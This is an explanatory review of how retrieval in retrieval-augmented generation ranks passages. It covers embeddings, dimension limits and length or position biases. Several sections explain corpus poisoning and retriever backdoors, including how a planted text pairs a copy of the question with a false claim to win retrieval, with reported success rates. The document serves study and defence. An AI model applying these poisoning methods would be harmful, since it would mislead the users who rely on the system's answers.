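# Security and bias risks from the retrieval components of retrieval-augmented generation systems

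## How retrieval decides what a language model reads

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of texts, called the corpus, selects a few, and gives them to a language model together with the question. The model's weights stay as they were when training ended, and only the text it receives changes from one question to the next. Patrick Lewis and colleagues coined the term RAG in 2020. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls RAG the default way to adapt a model to knowledge that its weights do not hold, such as a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news.

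A corpus may hold millions of texts, but the model usually receives between five and twenty extracts, and the rest of the corpus has no effect on that answer. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, therefore describe the search step as the system's "primary decision-making component". Anyone who can influence that step can influence the answer without access to the language model.

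### Building the index

Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. A program cuts each document into passages (also called chunks), the units the system later fetches. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, whose method set the pattern for later systems, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) cut the English Wikipedia into about 21 million blocks of 100 words. The search service in OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide cuts files by default into passages of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Each passage overlaps the next by 400 tokens, so most of the text appears in two passages.

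Cutting text into pieces can lose an answer before the search begins. If a cut splits the sentence that contains the answer, neither half may be useful. The experiment in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used pieces of 80 to 140 tokens without overlap, discarded very short ones, and checked at each size whether the correct answer had survived. This check separates answers lost in the cutting from answers the search failed to find.

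Next, an embedding model, or embedder, turns every passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Karpukhin and colleagues used 768 numbers per passage. Alibaba's open models, described in *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), use between 1,024 and 4,096, depending on the size of the model. A single number in the list means little, but texts that the embedder treats as similar get vectors that lie close together.

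The program then stores the vectors in an index, a data structure for finding near neighbours quickly. Karpukhin and colleagues spent 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors computing the vectors and another 8.5 hours building the index, but one server could then process 995 questions a second and return 100 passages for each. This speed depends on computing the passage vectors in advance, so the embedder has to compress each passage without access to the questions people will ask.

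### Ranking by similarity

When a question arrives, the embedder turns it into a vector too. The retriever, the part of the system that ranks passages, then compares the question's vector with those in the index. The simplest comparison is the dot product:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q) \cdot E_P(p)$$

Here *q* is the question, *p* a passage, and *E* the encoder that produces the vector; some systems use one encoder for both, others a separate one for each. The dot product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Many systems use cosine similarity instead, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their direction counts:

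$$\cos(q,p) = \frac{E_Q(q) \cdot E_P(p)}{\lVert E_Q(q)\rVert \, \lVert E_P(p)\rVert}$$

The retriever sorts the passages by score and keeps the *k* highest, the top-k.

Suppose an employee asks a company assistant, "How many days of parental leave do employees get?", and the corpus holds three passages. To keep the arithmetic simple, each vector has only two numbers, and the values are invented.

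| Text | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| The question | (0.8, 0.6) | |
| A. "How many days of parental leave do employees get? Many employees ask us this." | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 |
| B. "New mothers and fathers may stay at home for 80 working days on full pay." | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.0 = 0.80 |
| C. "The canteen serves lunch from noon until two." | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.00 |

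Passage A ranks first but contains no answer, only the employee's question and a remark. If *k* is 1, the language model receives only passage A and must decline or guess. If *k* is 2, it also receives passage B and can answer. The dot product and the cosine give the same ranking here because all four vectors have length 1, but the rankings can differ when lengths vary. If the embedder had given passage B the longer vector (1.5, 0.0), its dot product would rise to 1.20 and put it first, while its cosine would stay at 0.80 and leave it second.

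Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested texts similar to passage A in *PoisonedRAG*. As a baseline for their attacks, they planted texts that merely repeated the question in a corpus of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. With five planted texts per question and a top-k of five, the copies took every place and displaced every passage that might have helped. They produced the intended false answer for only 3% of questions, since a repeated question asserts nothing.

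Embedders can also get this right. OpenAI's guide compares three sentences with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence that says the first lunar landing was in July 1969 has the highest embedding similarity, 65%, although it shares no words with the question. A sentence about eating a delicious moon cake shares the most words but has a similarity of only 28%. Finding out how often real embedders behave like the toy one requires measurement.

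### How embedders learn what counts as similar

Nobody writes down rules for what makes two texts similar. Developers train the embedder on pairs, each consisting of a question and a text that answers it, and the training adjusts the weights until the members of a pair lie close together and other texts lie further off. This is contrastive training. The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) gives the usual formula for the error that training tries to reduce:

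$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,p^{+})/\tau)}{\sum_{p \in S} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,p)/\tau)}$$

Here *p*⁺ is the relevant passage, and *S* is the set containing it and some irrelevant passages, called negatives. The temperature τ sets how sharply the formula separates high scores from slightly lower ones. The fraction is the share of the total score that goes to the relevant passage, and it behaves like a probability. In the parental-leave example, with τ at 0.1, passage B gets about 17% of the total and passage A gets nearly all the rest, so the error is 1.78. A training step on this example would move B towards the question and A away from it.

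The choice of negatives considerably affects retrieval accuracy. Karpukhin and colleagues trained on batches of 128 questions and used the relevant passage for each question as a negative for the other 127, which takes little extra computation. Most of these negatives are easy to rule out, as when a passage about the Dalai Lama is paired with a question about a cartoon. So they added one passage per question that keyword search ranked highly but that lacked the answer. This raised the share of development questions with an answer in the top five passages from 55.8% to 65.8%. Passage A is this kind of "hard" negative, and an embedder trained on few of them has had little pressure to distinguish A from B.

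Some researchers use keyword search or a language model to produce the pairs that train an embedder. For three of their datasets, Karpukhin and colleagues had questions and answers but no marked passages, so they labeled as relevant the highest-ranked keyword search result that contained the answer. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write about 150 million pairs for the first stage of training. For the second stage, they kept about 12 million of those pairs, all with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

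The only signal in the formula is the label that marks one passage as relevant. The formula doesn't include whether a passage is true, who wrote it, or when. If the passages labeled relevant also tend to be shorter or more formal than the others, the embedder can lower its error by giving higher scores to short or formal passages, and every system that uses the embedder will have the same bias.

### Keyword search, combinations and rerankers

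A dense retriever ranks passages by how close their embeddings are to the question's. Sparse retrieval, the older kind, ranks them by the words they share with the question. Its standard formula is BM25, which researchers in London developed over the 1980s and 1990s. BM25 adds up the question's words that occur in a passage, giving rare words more weight and correcting for the passage's length. This kind of retrieval is called sparse because its vectors have a slot for every word in the vocabulary, and nearly all the slots hold zero.

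Keyword search and embedding-based search fail on different questions. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage that calls Sauron the villain. A keyword search has trouble connecting them, while an embedder can place "bad guy" near "villain". On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, their dense retriever put an answer among the top 20 passages for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, another question set, BM25 did better, with 68.8% against 63.2%. The people who wrote the SQuAD questions had the passage in front of them and reused its words, which suited BM25. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) compared ten retrieval systems on 18 datasets they had not been trained on, and found that dense retrievers often did worse than BM25. Embedders have improved a great deal since, but Tang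 and colleagues still recommend keyword matching for identifiers, proper names and code.

Many systems therefore run both and merge the two rankings, which is called hybrid retrieval. OpenAI lets its customers set how much weight each ranking gets. A planted text may then have to rank well in both, although a text that contains the question word for word will tend to do so.

A reranker is a second, slower model that reorders the retriever's candidates. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes two selections, in which the retriever picks candidates from the whole corpus and the reranker picks a smaller final set from those. The reranker processes the question and one candidate together, so it can compare them word by word, whereas the retriever compares only a finished vector for each. In the Qwen3 series, the reranker is a language model that judges whether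 the document fits the question, and the score comes from how likely it is to continue with "yes" rather than "no". These scores can't be computed in advance, and scoring the whole corpus would take millions of model runs for a single question, so the fast retriever has to go first.

Thakur and colleagues found that reranking systems were among the most accurate they compared, but also among those that needed the most computation. A reranker cannot recover a passage that the retriever left out. It also adds little if it ranks passages by the same signal as the retriever. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that reranking by cosine similarity a second time had little effect. Rerankers stop some planted documents, but not enough of them, according to the title of Yang and colleagues' paper.

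Finally, the program places the surviving passages in the prompt, normally next to the question. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the documentation for a product that the company scheduled to close in August 2026, gives a limit of 20 passages and a budget of 16,000 tokens for most models. The review *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that the model may treat this text as trusted context, because the program inserts it automatically.

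In newer systems, the language model works as an agent that decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. If it notices that the results are poor, it can reword the query and try again. But it doesn't control how the results are ranked. Each new search uses the same embedder and index, and gives a planted document another chance to be retrieved.

### Measures of retrieval and of attack

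Three measures recur in the research. Recall at *k* is the share of all the relevant passages in the corpus that the retriever places in its top-k:

$$\mathrm{Recall@}k = \frac{\text{relevant passages in the top-}k}{\text{all relevant passages}}$$

In the parental-leave example, only passage B is relevant, so recall at 1 is 0 and recall at 2 is 1. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) treats recall as the most directly useful measure for RAG because it shows how much of the relevant material reaches the language model. The percentages from Karpukhin and colleagues are for a related but looser measure, top-k accuracy, which is the share of questions for which at least one of the top k passages contains the answer.

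Recall ignores order within the top-k. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, takes it into account. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as

$$\mathrm{nDCG@}k = \frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\mathrm{IDCG@}k}, \qquad \mathrm{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where *rel* is the relevance grade of the passage at rank *i*, and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible order. A relevant passage counts in full at rank 1, for 0.63 at rank 2 and for 0.5 at rank 3. The toy ranking, with its one relevant passage in second place, has an nDCG at 2 of 0.63. Thakur and colleagues chose nDCG at 10 as the common measure for BEIR, and it has remained the standard figure there.

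Both measures come from search engines for people, who read down a list and skip what looks useless. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) showed that such measures can suit language models badly. The researchers gave six models one relevant passage along with four irrelevant ones, which were either harmless or likely to mislead the model into answering from them. The misleading passages lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points; one Qwen model fell from 87.8% to 78.7%. Recall and nDCG don't capture this difference because they count every irrelevant passage as zero, whatever harm it does. A planted falsehood therefore lowers a retriever's score no more than a harmless irrelevant passage in the same position.

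Attack success rate is the share of targeted questions that get the answer the attacker chose. It covers only the questions the attacker prepared for, so a system with a rate of 90% can still answer almost everybody else normally. The counting is also fairly crude. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response, so a response that mentioned the false claim in order to reject it would also count. When they judged the responses by reading them, the rate for one attack on a system using GPT-4 was 92% instead of 97%. The gap is tolerable, though it could widen with models that are better at spotting and discussing a contradiction.

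An attack succeeds only if the planted text reaches the top-k, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition, and then leads the model to give the attacker's answer, which they call the generation condition. The texts that only repeated the question always met the retrieval condition but almost never met the generation condition.

### Three ways to steer an answer

The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) divides a RAG system into the corpus, which determines what information is available; the retriever, which selects from it; and the language model, which turns the selection into a response. An attacker can target the corpus or the retriever, but retrieval can also go wrong without an attacker.

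Corpus poisoning means adding or altering texts so that the system retrieves them and changes its answers. The attacker tailors the texts to the retriever without changing the retriever itself. Researchers call the attack white-box if the attacker knows the retriever's weights, and black-box if not. Knowing the weights lets the attacker adjust the wording based on the retriever's actual scores.

Altering the retriever means changing the weights that produce the vectors. Security researchers worry most about the retriever backdoor, in which the altered model returns chosen passages for chosen questions and otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary accuracy tests don't detect the change. Someone with access to the index could get a similar result by overwriting stored vectors without changing the text.

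Retrieval bias is a systematic preference in the ranking for a feature other than relevance, such as length, style, group or viewpoint. It involves no tampering and may be unintentional.

Who is in a position to do each of these depends on the system.

| System | Writing to the corpus | Altering the retriever | Skew in an untampered retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company knowledge base | Employees and contractors with editing rights; outside authors of documents that the company imports | Staff who run the search system; whoever published the embedder or handled the copy the company downloaded | Comes from the embedder's developer; the company takes it on by choosing that model |
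| System built on a public wiki | Any editor whose change is in place when the operator copies the wiki | The operator's staff and the embedder's publisher, but not the wiki's editors | Comes from the embedder's developer; affects which articles surface, whatever the editors' care for balance |
| Assistant that searches the web | Anyone who can publish a page and get a search engine to index it | Staff and suppliers of the search provider | Comes from the search provider's training data and ranking choices, which outsiders can seldom inspect |

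*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) starts from an imbalance in who controls the parts of a RAG system. The organisation that runs the system controls the retriever, the language model and the prompt, while text enters the corpus from editors, indexers, third parties and its own contributors. Zou and colleagues cite what they call a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A company's internal corpus has fewer authors, and most of them would put themselves at risk by tampering with it. But it may also include shared documentation and imported material that no one at the company has read closely.

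Altering a retriever takes more access than altering the corpus. Zou and colleagues consider it difficult when the model comes straight from a large technology company. Many systems get theirs elsewhere. For example, ChatRTX, a RAG program from the chip maker NVIDIA, used by default an embedder that anyone can download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Open publication also helps attackers who target the corpus, because they can download the same weights and practise a white-box attack on their own computers.

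Skew affects more questions than either attack. An attacker has to pick targets, whereas a preference for short passages, for example, slightly affects the results for every question. Anyone who discovers the skew can also exploit it. A seller who learns that a shopping assistant's retriever favours short product pages can shorten their own pages to rank higher. This requires no false statements, so a check for planted falsehoods would not detect it.

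## Theory: what similarity between embeddings can and cannot guarantee

The similarity score used to rank passages depends only on the question and the text of each passage. If the same sentence appears in the staff handbook and on an anonymous web page, both copies get the same vector and the same score. An author's name affects the score only if it is part of the text, and an attacker can also write "official HR policy" in a passage.

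Similarity scores don't separate true answers from false ones. "Parental leave is 80 working days" and "Parental leave is 8 working days" both answer a question about the length of parental leave, so a good embedder will place both close to that question. In a carefully edited corpus, the top-ranked passage is usually true, but so is the last-ranked one, because their accuracy comes from the editing rather than the ranking.

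The similarity score also does not depend on who is asking. A director and a trainee who type the same question about planned redundancies get the same ranking, so if the trainee is not allowed to read the board's minutes, a separate filter has to remove them from the results.

In code search, researchers can directly measure the gap between closeness and correctness by running the code that a search returns. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) did this for 939 queries. The best embedder, Google's Gemini Embedding 2, always had working code in its top ten results but ranked it first for only 33% of queries.

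### The poisoning problem

Zou and colleagues state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks *M* target questions and a false answer *R* for each, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?". If *D* is the corpus, the attacker looks for a set of added texts, Γ, that maximises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\Big(\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q_i;\ \mathcal{E}(Q_i;\, D\cup\Gamma)\big)=R_i\Big)$$

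Here 𝓔 is the top-k passages from the enlarged corpus, and the indicator 𝕀 is 1 when the language model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise. The expression is the attack success rate. In this threat model, the attacker can add a few texts per question but can't read the corpus or query the language model, so they can't calculate the expression. Zou and colleagues therefore derive the retrieval and generation conditions, which apply to each text on its own.

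The retrieval condition comes from 𝓔. To meet it, a planted text must score higher than the passage currently in *k*-th place. In the parental-leave example with *k* = 2, the text must score above 0.80. To take both places, the attacker needs two texts that each score above 0.96.

The generation condition comes from the rest of the expression. Since the attacker doesn't know which other passages will be there, Zou and colleagues simplify the condition by requiring that the model give the false answer when the text is the only passage. They reason that such a text is also more likely to work alongside other passages, but this is a working assumption. A text that works alone may fail alongside four passages that contradict it, and two planted texts might work together although neither would alone.

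The conditions can conflict. A bare copy of the question meets the first but not the second. A long, persuasive article about Tim Cook's new job might lead the model to the false answer but lie closer to questions about Apple than to the target question. Zou and colleagues address this by joining two pieces of text, *P* = *S* ⊕ *I*. They first write *I* to produce the false answer, then write *S* so that the whole text is close to the question and *I* still produces the false answer. An attacker who doesn't know the retriever's weights can use the question itself as *S*. This method reached a 97% success rate in one of their tests, which raises the question of why *I* doesn't move the combined text too far from the question.

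### Why a planted text stays close to the question

Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, give a geometric explanation. When they append a text *p* to a question *q*, the embedding (written *f*) does move, but mostly at a right angle to the question's own vector:

$$f(q\oplus p)\approx f(q)+v, \qquad v\cdot f(q)\approx 0$$

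They call this orthogonal augmentation. A perpendicular shift doesn't change the dot product, so the combined text scores about as high as the question alone. In the two-number example, the question is (0.8, 0.6). Suppose an appended false claim shifts it by (−0.6, 0.8), to (0.2, 1.4). The dot product with the question is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.4 = 1.00, which is higher than the score of every passage in the table.

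Cosine similarity is less favourable to the attacker. The same text has a cosine of only 0.71 with the question, so it ranks below the passage with the real answer, at 0.80. The derivation by Xian and colleagues covers the dot product. With the cosine, the planted text stays close to the question only if the shift is fairly short compared with the question's vector.

To test the property, they appended texts to medical exam questions and measured the angle between the resulting shift in the embedding and the question's embedding. Average angles ranged from 93 to 99 degrees for Contriever, a general-purpose retriever, and from 96 to 99 degrees for MedCPT, a biomedical one. As they state it, the property requires *p* and *q* to be nearly perpendicular, yet the angle stayed in that range even for texts whose embeddings were close to the question's. The property is best read as a regularity in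 the retrievers they measured, since nobody has shown that every embedder must have it.

Planted texts that open with the question can also outrank genuine passages because even the highest-ranked genuine passages lie surprisingly far from the question. With Contriever, the five nearest textbook passages were on average about 70 degrees from the question, and their dot products with it were only 15% to 28% of the question's dot product with itself. With MedCPT, the angles were 41 to 53 degrees. A planted text's embedding can therefore shift far from the question's before genuine passages outrank it. Even under cosine similarity, a perpendicular shift would have to be about 2.7 times as long as the question's vector to move the planted text 70 degrees away, or 1.1 times as long to reach MedCPT's typical 48 degrees.

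Xian and colleagues then checked how often such texts are retrieved, in 225 combinations:

| Part of the test | What they varied |
|---|---|
| Corpus (3) | Medical textbooks (126,000 documents), the clinical reference StatPearls (301,000), and a sample of 2 million PubMed abstracts |
| Retriever (3) | Contriever, MedCPT, and SPECTER, which is built for scientific papers |
| Questions (5) | Three sets of medical exam questions and two of biomedical research questions |
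| Appended information (5) | Invented personal data, invented diagnoses, and three kinds of misleading passage taken from the work of Zou and colleagues |

The researchers counted an attack as successful when the planted text ranked first or second for its question. Success rates ranged from 58% to 100%. With Contriever, they were around 60% for one question set and at least 99% for another, whatever information the attacker appended. The researchers suspect that long questions are easier to attack because the appended text changes their meaning less. Even after GPT-4 rephrased the questions, the planted texts still ranked in the top two about 80% of the time in most cases.

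These figures concern only the retrieval condition, since they don't depend on whether a language model accepted the retrieved text. The 225 combinations also provide less evidence than 225 independent results would. For MedCPT and Contriever, 42 of the 50 rates on StatPearls match those on PubMed to two decimals, although the PubMed sample is more than six times as large.

### Which sets of passages an embedding can return

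Many questions need several passages at once, but even without an attacker, geometry limits how passages can be ranked. Suppose each vector has one number, and three passages have the values 1, 2 and 3. A positive question vector ranks them 3, 2, 1, and a negative one ranks them 1, 2, 3, so no question can put the middle passage first. Longer vectors allow more rankings, but still a limited number.

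Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a version of this for vectors of any length. Take *n* passages whose vectors have *d* numbers, or dimensions, and length 1. For every possible set of *k* passages, require a question vector that scores each member at least 2γ higher than any passage outside the set. Then

$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d\ \ge\ \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

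The proof is a packing argument. The question vectors for any two different sets must be at least 2γ apart, because a vector that clearly favours one set can't also clearly favour the other. Balls of radius γ around these vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, so comparing volumes gives the limit.

With γ at 0.1, being able to return every possible set of 10 passages from a million takes at least 52 dimensions, and every set of 1,000 takes at least 3,296. Common embedders have several hundred to about 4,000 dimensions, so a system that fetches ten passages far exceeds the proven minimum. Weller and colleagues argue that the practical requirement is much higher. They left out text and had an optimiser adjust the vectors directly until every pair of documents could be retrieved. With 100 documents, this took more than 18 dimensions, whereas the formula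 gives 4. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that 1,024 dimensions would stop being enough at about 4 million documents.

They also built a test set, LIMIT, in very simple language. It has 50,000 short profiles of people and what they like, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes quokkas?". Each question has exactly two correct profiles. The correct profiles all come from a group of 46 people, and the questions cover nearly all of the group's 1,035 possible pairs.

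According to *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a summary of the work, the best embedder found 19% of the correct profiles in its top 100, and Google's Gemini embedder found about 10%. BM25, a keyword search method, found nearly 90%. ModernColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for each token and matches them one by one, found 65%. In a smaller version that Weller and colleagues made with only the 46 relevant profiles, the best embedder still put fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 profiles together with the questions, got every question right. BM25's score on the small version fell by 89% when the researchers replaced the liked things with synonyms.

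### Is dimension really the cause?

Weller and colleagues attributed these failures mainly to the number of embedding dimensions. Four later papers confirm that embedders fail this way but reject or heavily qualify that explanation.

S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point out that 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough to score any *k* documents above all the others, if the score gap can be arbitrarily small. For LIMIT, where *k* = 2, that is five dimensions. The construction numbers the documents 1 to *n* and gives document *j* the vector (1, *j*, *j*², …, *j*²ᵏ). A question vector then holds the coefficients of a polynomial whose value at *j* is document *j*'s score, and a polynomial of degree 2*k* can be positive at any *k* of these numbers and negative at the rest. Wang, Yin and colleagues, in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically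 Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval*, also find that the required dimension grows with *k*, not with corpus size.

Such embeddings exist in theory, but their score gaps can be so small that a slight change of wording would change the ranking, so a useful embedding needs some margin. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*) is both necessary and sufficient for a margin of the largest possible order. That number grows very slowly with the corpus. But Wang and colleagues put the ceiling on the score gap at about 1/√*k* for a large corpus, so a gap of 0.2 for every set is impossible once sets exceed about 25 passages, however long the vectors. The figure of 3,296 dimensions for sets of 1,000 is therefore a minimum for a gap that no number of dimensions can achieve.

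Bangachev and colleagues also reran the experiment with freely adjustable vectors. They got similar results with the contrastive training formula that Weller and colleagues had used, but with a different formula, the sigmoid loss, they needed close to five dimensions almost regardless of the number of documents. The extrapolation to 4 million documents therefore reflects the choice of training method more than a geometric limit.

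The cause of the failures is less settled. S and colleagues blame unfamiliar material (few real documents are long lists of unrelated likes) and a mismatch between what embedders treat as similar and what counts as relevant here. Further training on part of LIMIT raised one small embedder's recall at 10 on the rest from about 1% to 40%. The same training lowered its recall at 100 on MS MARCO, a standard set of web searches, from 63% to 38%. Weller and colleagues had tried something similar and reached at most 2.8% recall at 10 on LIMIT. They used a different embedder and trained it on things that no test question mentioned, which may account for some of the difference.

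Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, looked beyond LIMIT, at 20 datasets. They kept the passage vectors fixed and computed, for each question, the best vector they could find for retrieving the right passages. These vectors reached a recall of at least 95% on nearly all the datasets. The vectors that actual embedders produced for the same questions rarely got above 50%, and often stayed below 25%. So a vector that would find the right passages usually exists, but the embedder fails to produce it. With further training, the models mostly memorised. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, a Qwen3 embedder reached 98% on the questions it had trained on and 25% on new ones.

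Wikum and colleagues also constructed a task in which a small network could retrieve perfectly, but any learner that uses only averages over the training data would need exponentially many such averages to beat chance. The task is artificial, and they show that a method working from individual examples solves it quickly. They acknowledge that better training might close much of the gap they measured.

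### Missed evidence and attacks

Whichever explanation is right, a top-k list isn't guaranteed to contain the relevant passages, especially when a question connects documents that have little else in common. So if a RAG system's answer doesn't mention a contract or a side effect, that is only weak evidence that the corpus doesn't either. Some of the gaps are systematic. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf retrievers have blind spots for particular entities, and that simple classifiers can predict these blind spots.

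The risk also grows with the size of the corpus. S and colleagues found that the scores of irrelevant documents roughly follow a bell curve. If the relevant passage scores four standard deviations above the average irrelevant one, each irrelevant passage has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of outranking it. Probably none will among 10,000 passages, but about 32 will among a million, which pushes the relevant passage out of the top 20. When S and colleagues added a million web passages to a collection of scientific abstracts, recall at 10 fell by roughly 20%.

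These results imply little about attacks. The dimension limit applies when every set of passages must be retrievable, but an attacker needs only one set, for one question, that includes the planted text. The limit gives no reason to think that set can't be retrieved, and longer vectors wouldn't change what the score takes as input. Nor does doing well on LIMIT make the alternatives safer. BM25, for example, rewards shared words, so a planted text can raise its score by repeating the whole question. Guarantees against planted texts need a different kind of proof, such as the certified bounds that come with a few defences.

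However, an attack can be easier when the retriever misses the genuine answer, because the planted text then needs a lower score to be retrieved and the language model may receive nothing that contradicts it.

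## Tests with matched passages: what retrievers favour

Ordinary search results can't show which features of a passage's wording raise its similarity score, because features tend to occur together. If short passages rank high, the cause may be their length or their tendency to stick to one subject. Researchers therefore write two passages that differ in one feature and score both against the same question. A consistent difference in score shows that the retriever favours one version of that feature. The same method can reveal gender or political skew, and an organisation can use it to audit its own embedder.

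### Building the pairs

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built their pairs from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia texts in which annotators marked facts. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Albert Einstein, "educated at" and University of Zurich. A template turns the fact into a question, "Where was Albert Einstein educated?", and the object is the answer. The researchers kept only facts for which exactly one sentence in the text names both the subject and the answer. They could then move that sentence or change the sentences beside it and still know whether the passage contained the answer.

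Each test uses 250 questions, with one pair of passages per question. For each pair, the researchers subtracted one passage's score from the other's, and then calculated a paired t-statistic:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *d̄* is the average difference, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, and *n* is the number of pairs. With 250 pairs, a *t* above 1.97 or below −1.97 is unlikely to be due to chance. *t* measures how consistent a preference is, not how many places it moves a passage in the ranking, so a tiny difference that recurs in nearly every pair gives a large *t*. Dividing *t* by √*n* gives the average difference in standard deviations. With 250 pairs, a *t* of 15.8 means the average difference is one standard deviation. If the differences also follow a bell curve, the retriever prefers the same kind of passage in about 84% of pairs.

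### Short, literal, early and repeated

Fayyaz and colleagues found four preferences. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, reran each test with 200 pairs on six retrievers. The last column shows their averages.

| Preference | Passage with the higher score | Passage with the lower score | Average size of *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | The answer sentence alone | The answer sentence followed by the rest of the text | 15.6 |
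| Literal match | Names the subject exactly as the question does | Uses another name for the same subject | 8.9 |
| Position | The answer sentence comes first | The answer sentence comes last | 5.3 |
| Repetition | The answer sentence and two others that name the subject | The answer sentence and two others that don't | 5.2 |

Both passages contain the answer in all four tests. By the same bell-curve estimate, retrievers score the shorter passage higher in about 86% of pairs, and the passage with the early answer higher in about 65%. The preferences were statistically significant in 21 of the 24 combinations of retriever and feature.

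The preference for short passages probably arises because embedders compress each passage into one vector. Most of these embedders either average the vectors of the passage's tokens or use the vector of one special token. Either way, sentences about other matters dilute the answer. In one pair, the question is which series "Lost Verizon" belongs to. A single sentence that calls it an episode of The Simpsons scores higher than the same sentence followed by a plot summary. That ranking does little harm, since the short passage answers the question and uses fewer tokens. The preference becomes harmful when a short passage without the answer outranks a longer one that has it.

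Literal matching can hide a document that spells a name differently. For the question "When was Seyhun born?", a passage that calls the Iranian architect "Seyhun" scores higher than the same passage with "Houshang Seyhoun". A search of a company's files for a supplier's abbreviation may likewise miss documents that use its full name.

Fayyaz and colleagues also examined 60 search failures by hand before they designed the tests. They noted a long document in 33, a literal mismatch in 11, and the position of the answer in 2. Length therefore seems to matter more in practice than position, though 60 cases is a small sample.

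A separate test replaced the answer sentence with another sentence that named the subject but didn't give the answer. The best retrievers clearly preferred the passage with the answer, but often less consistently than they preferred brevity, literal matches and early position. The version of Contriever trained without relevance labels tended to score the passage without the answer higher.

Training can change which position a retriever favours. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) compares differently trained versions of the same models with the evidence at each of ten positions in a document. In one version of Qwen3-0.6B, the average cosine similarity with the question fell from 0.645 with the evidence in first place to about 0.632 in last place. In another version, it rose from 0.516 in first place to 0.537 in ninth. One version of ModernBERT had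 almost no preference, with similarity varying by only 0.002 across the positions. A bias towards the beginning is therefore not built into these models, and developers may be able to train it away.

### When the preferences combine

Fayyaz and colleagues then tested pairs of passages in which several preferences at once worked against the passage containing the answer. One pair uses the question "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?"

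| Passage | Content |
|---|---|
| Without the answer | The name of the game twice, then "Assassin's Creed Unity received mixed reviews upon its release." |
| With the answer | Four sentences about Isa, a town in Nigeria; a sentence that describes the game as "developed by Ubisoft Montreal and published by Ubisoft"; then the same four sentences about Isa again |

The passage without the answer is short, starts with the name from the question and repeats that name. All eight retrievers in this test nearly always scored it above the passage with the answer. The six conventional embedders each scored the passage with the answer higher in 0.4% to 2.4% of the 250 pairs. ColBERTv2, which matches texts token by token, did so in 7.6%, and ReasonIR-8B, the newest model in the test, in 8.0%.

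This test is deliberately hard. Few real passages surround one relevant sentence with eight about a Nigerian town, although splitting documents carelessly can put unrelated subjects in the same passage. The test also compares only two texts, while a real retriever returns several from a large corpus. Dragon+ chose correctly in only 1.2% of the pairs, but it placed 74% of the relevant passages in its top ten when searching 2.7 million passages drawn from Natural Questions. The low percentages show that surface features can outweigh an answer, but they do not show that these retrievers usually miss it.

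### The effect on answers

In their paper's summary, Fayyaz and colleagues attribute to these biases a 34% drop in performance compared with giving the language model no documents. That figure comes from a test in which they took the passage without the answer and added a sentence that gave a wrong one. In the example, the sentence named Electronic Arts as the publisher. They then gave this text to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as the only document.

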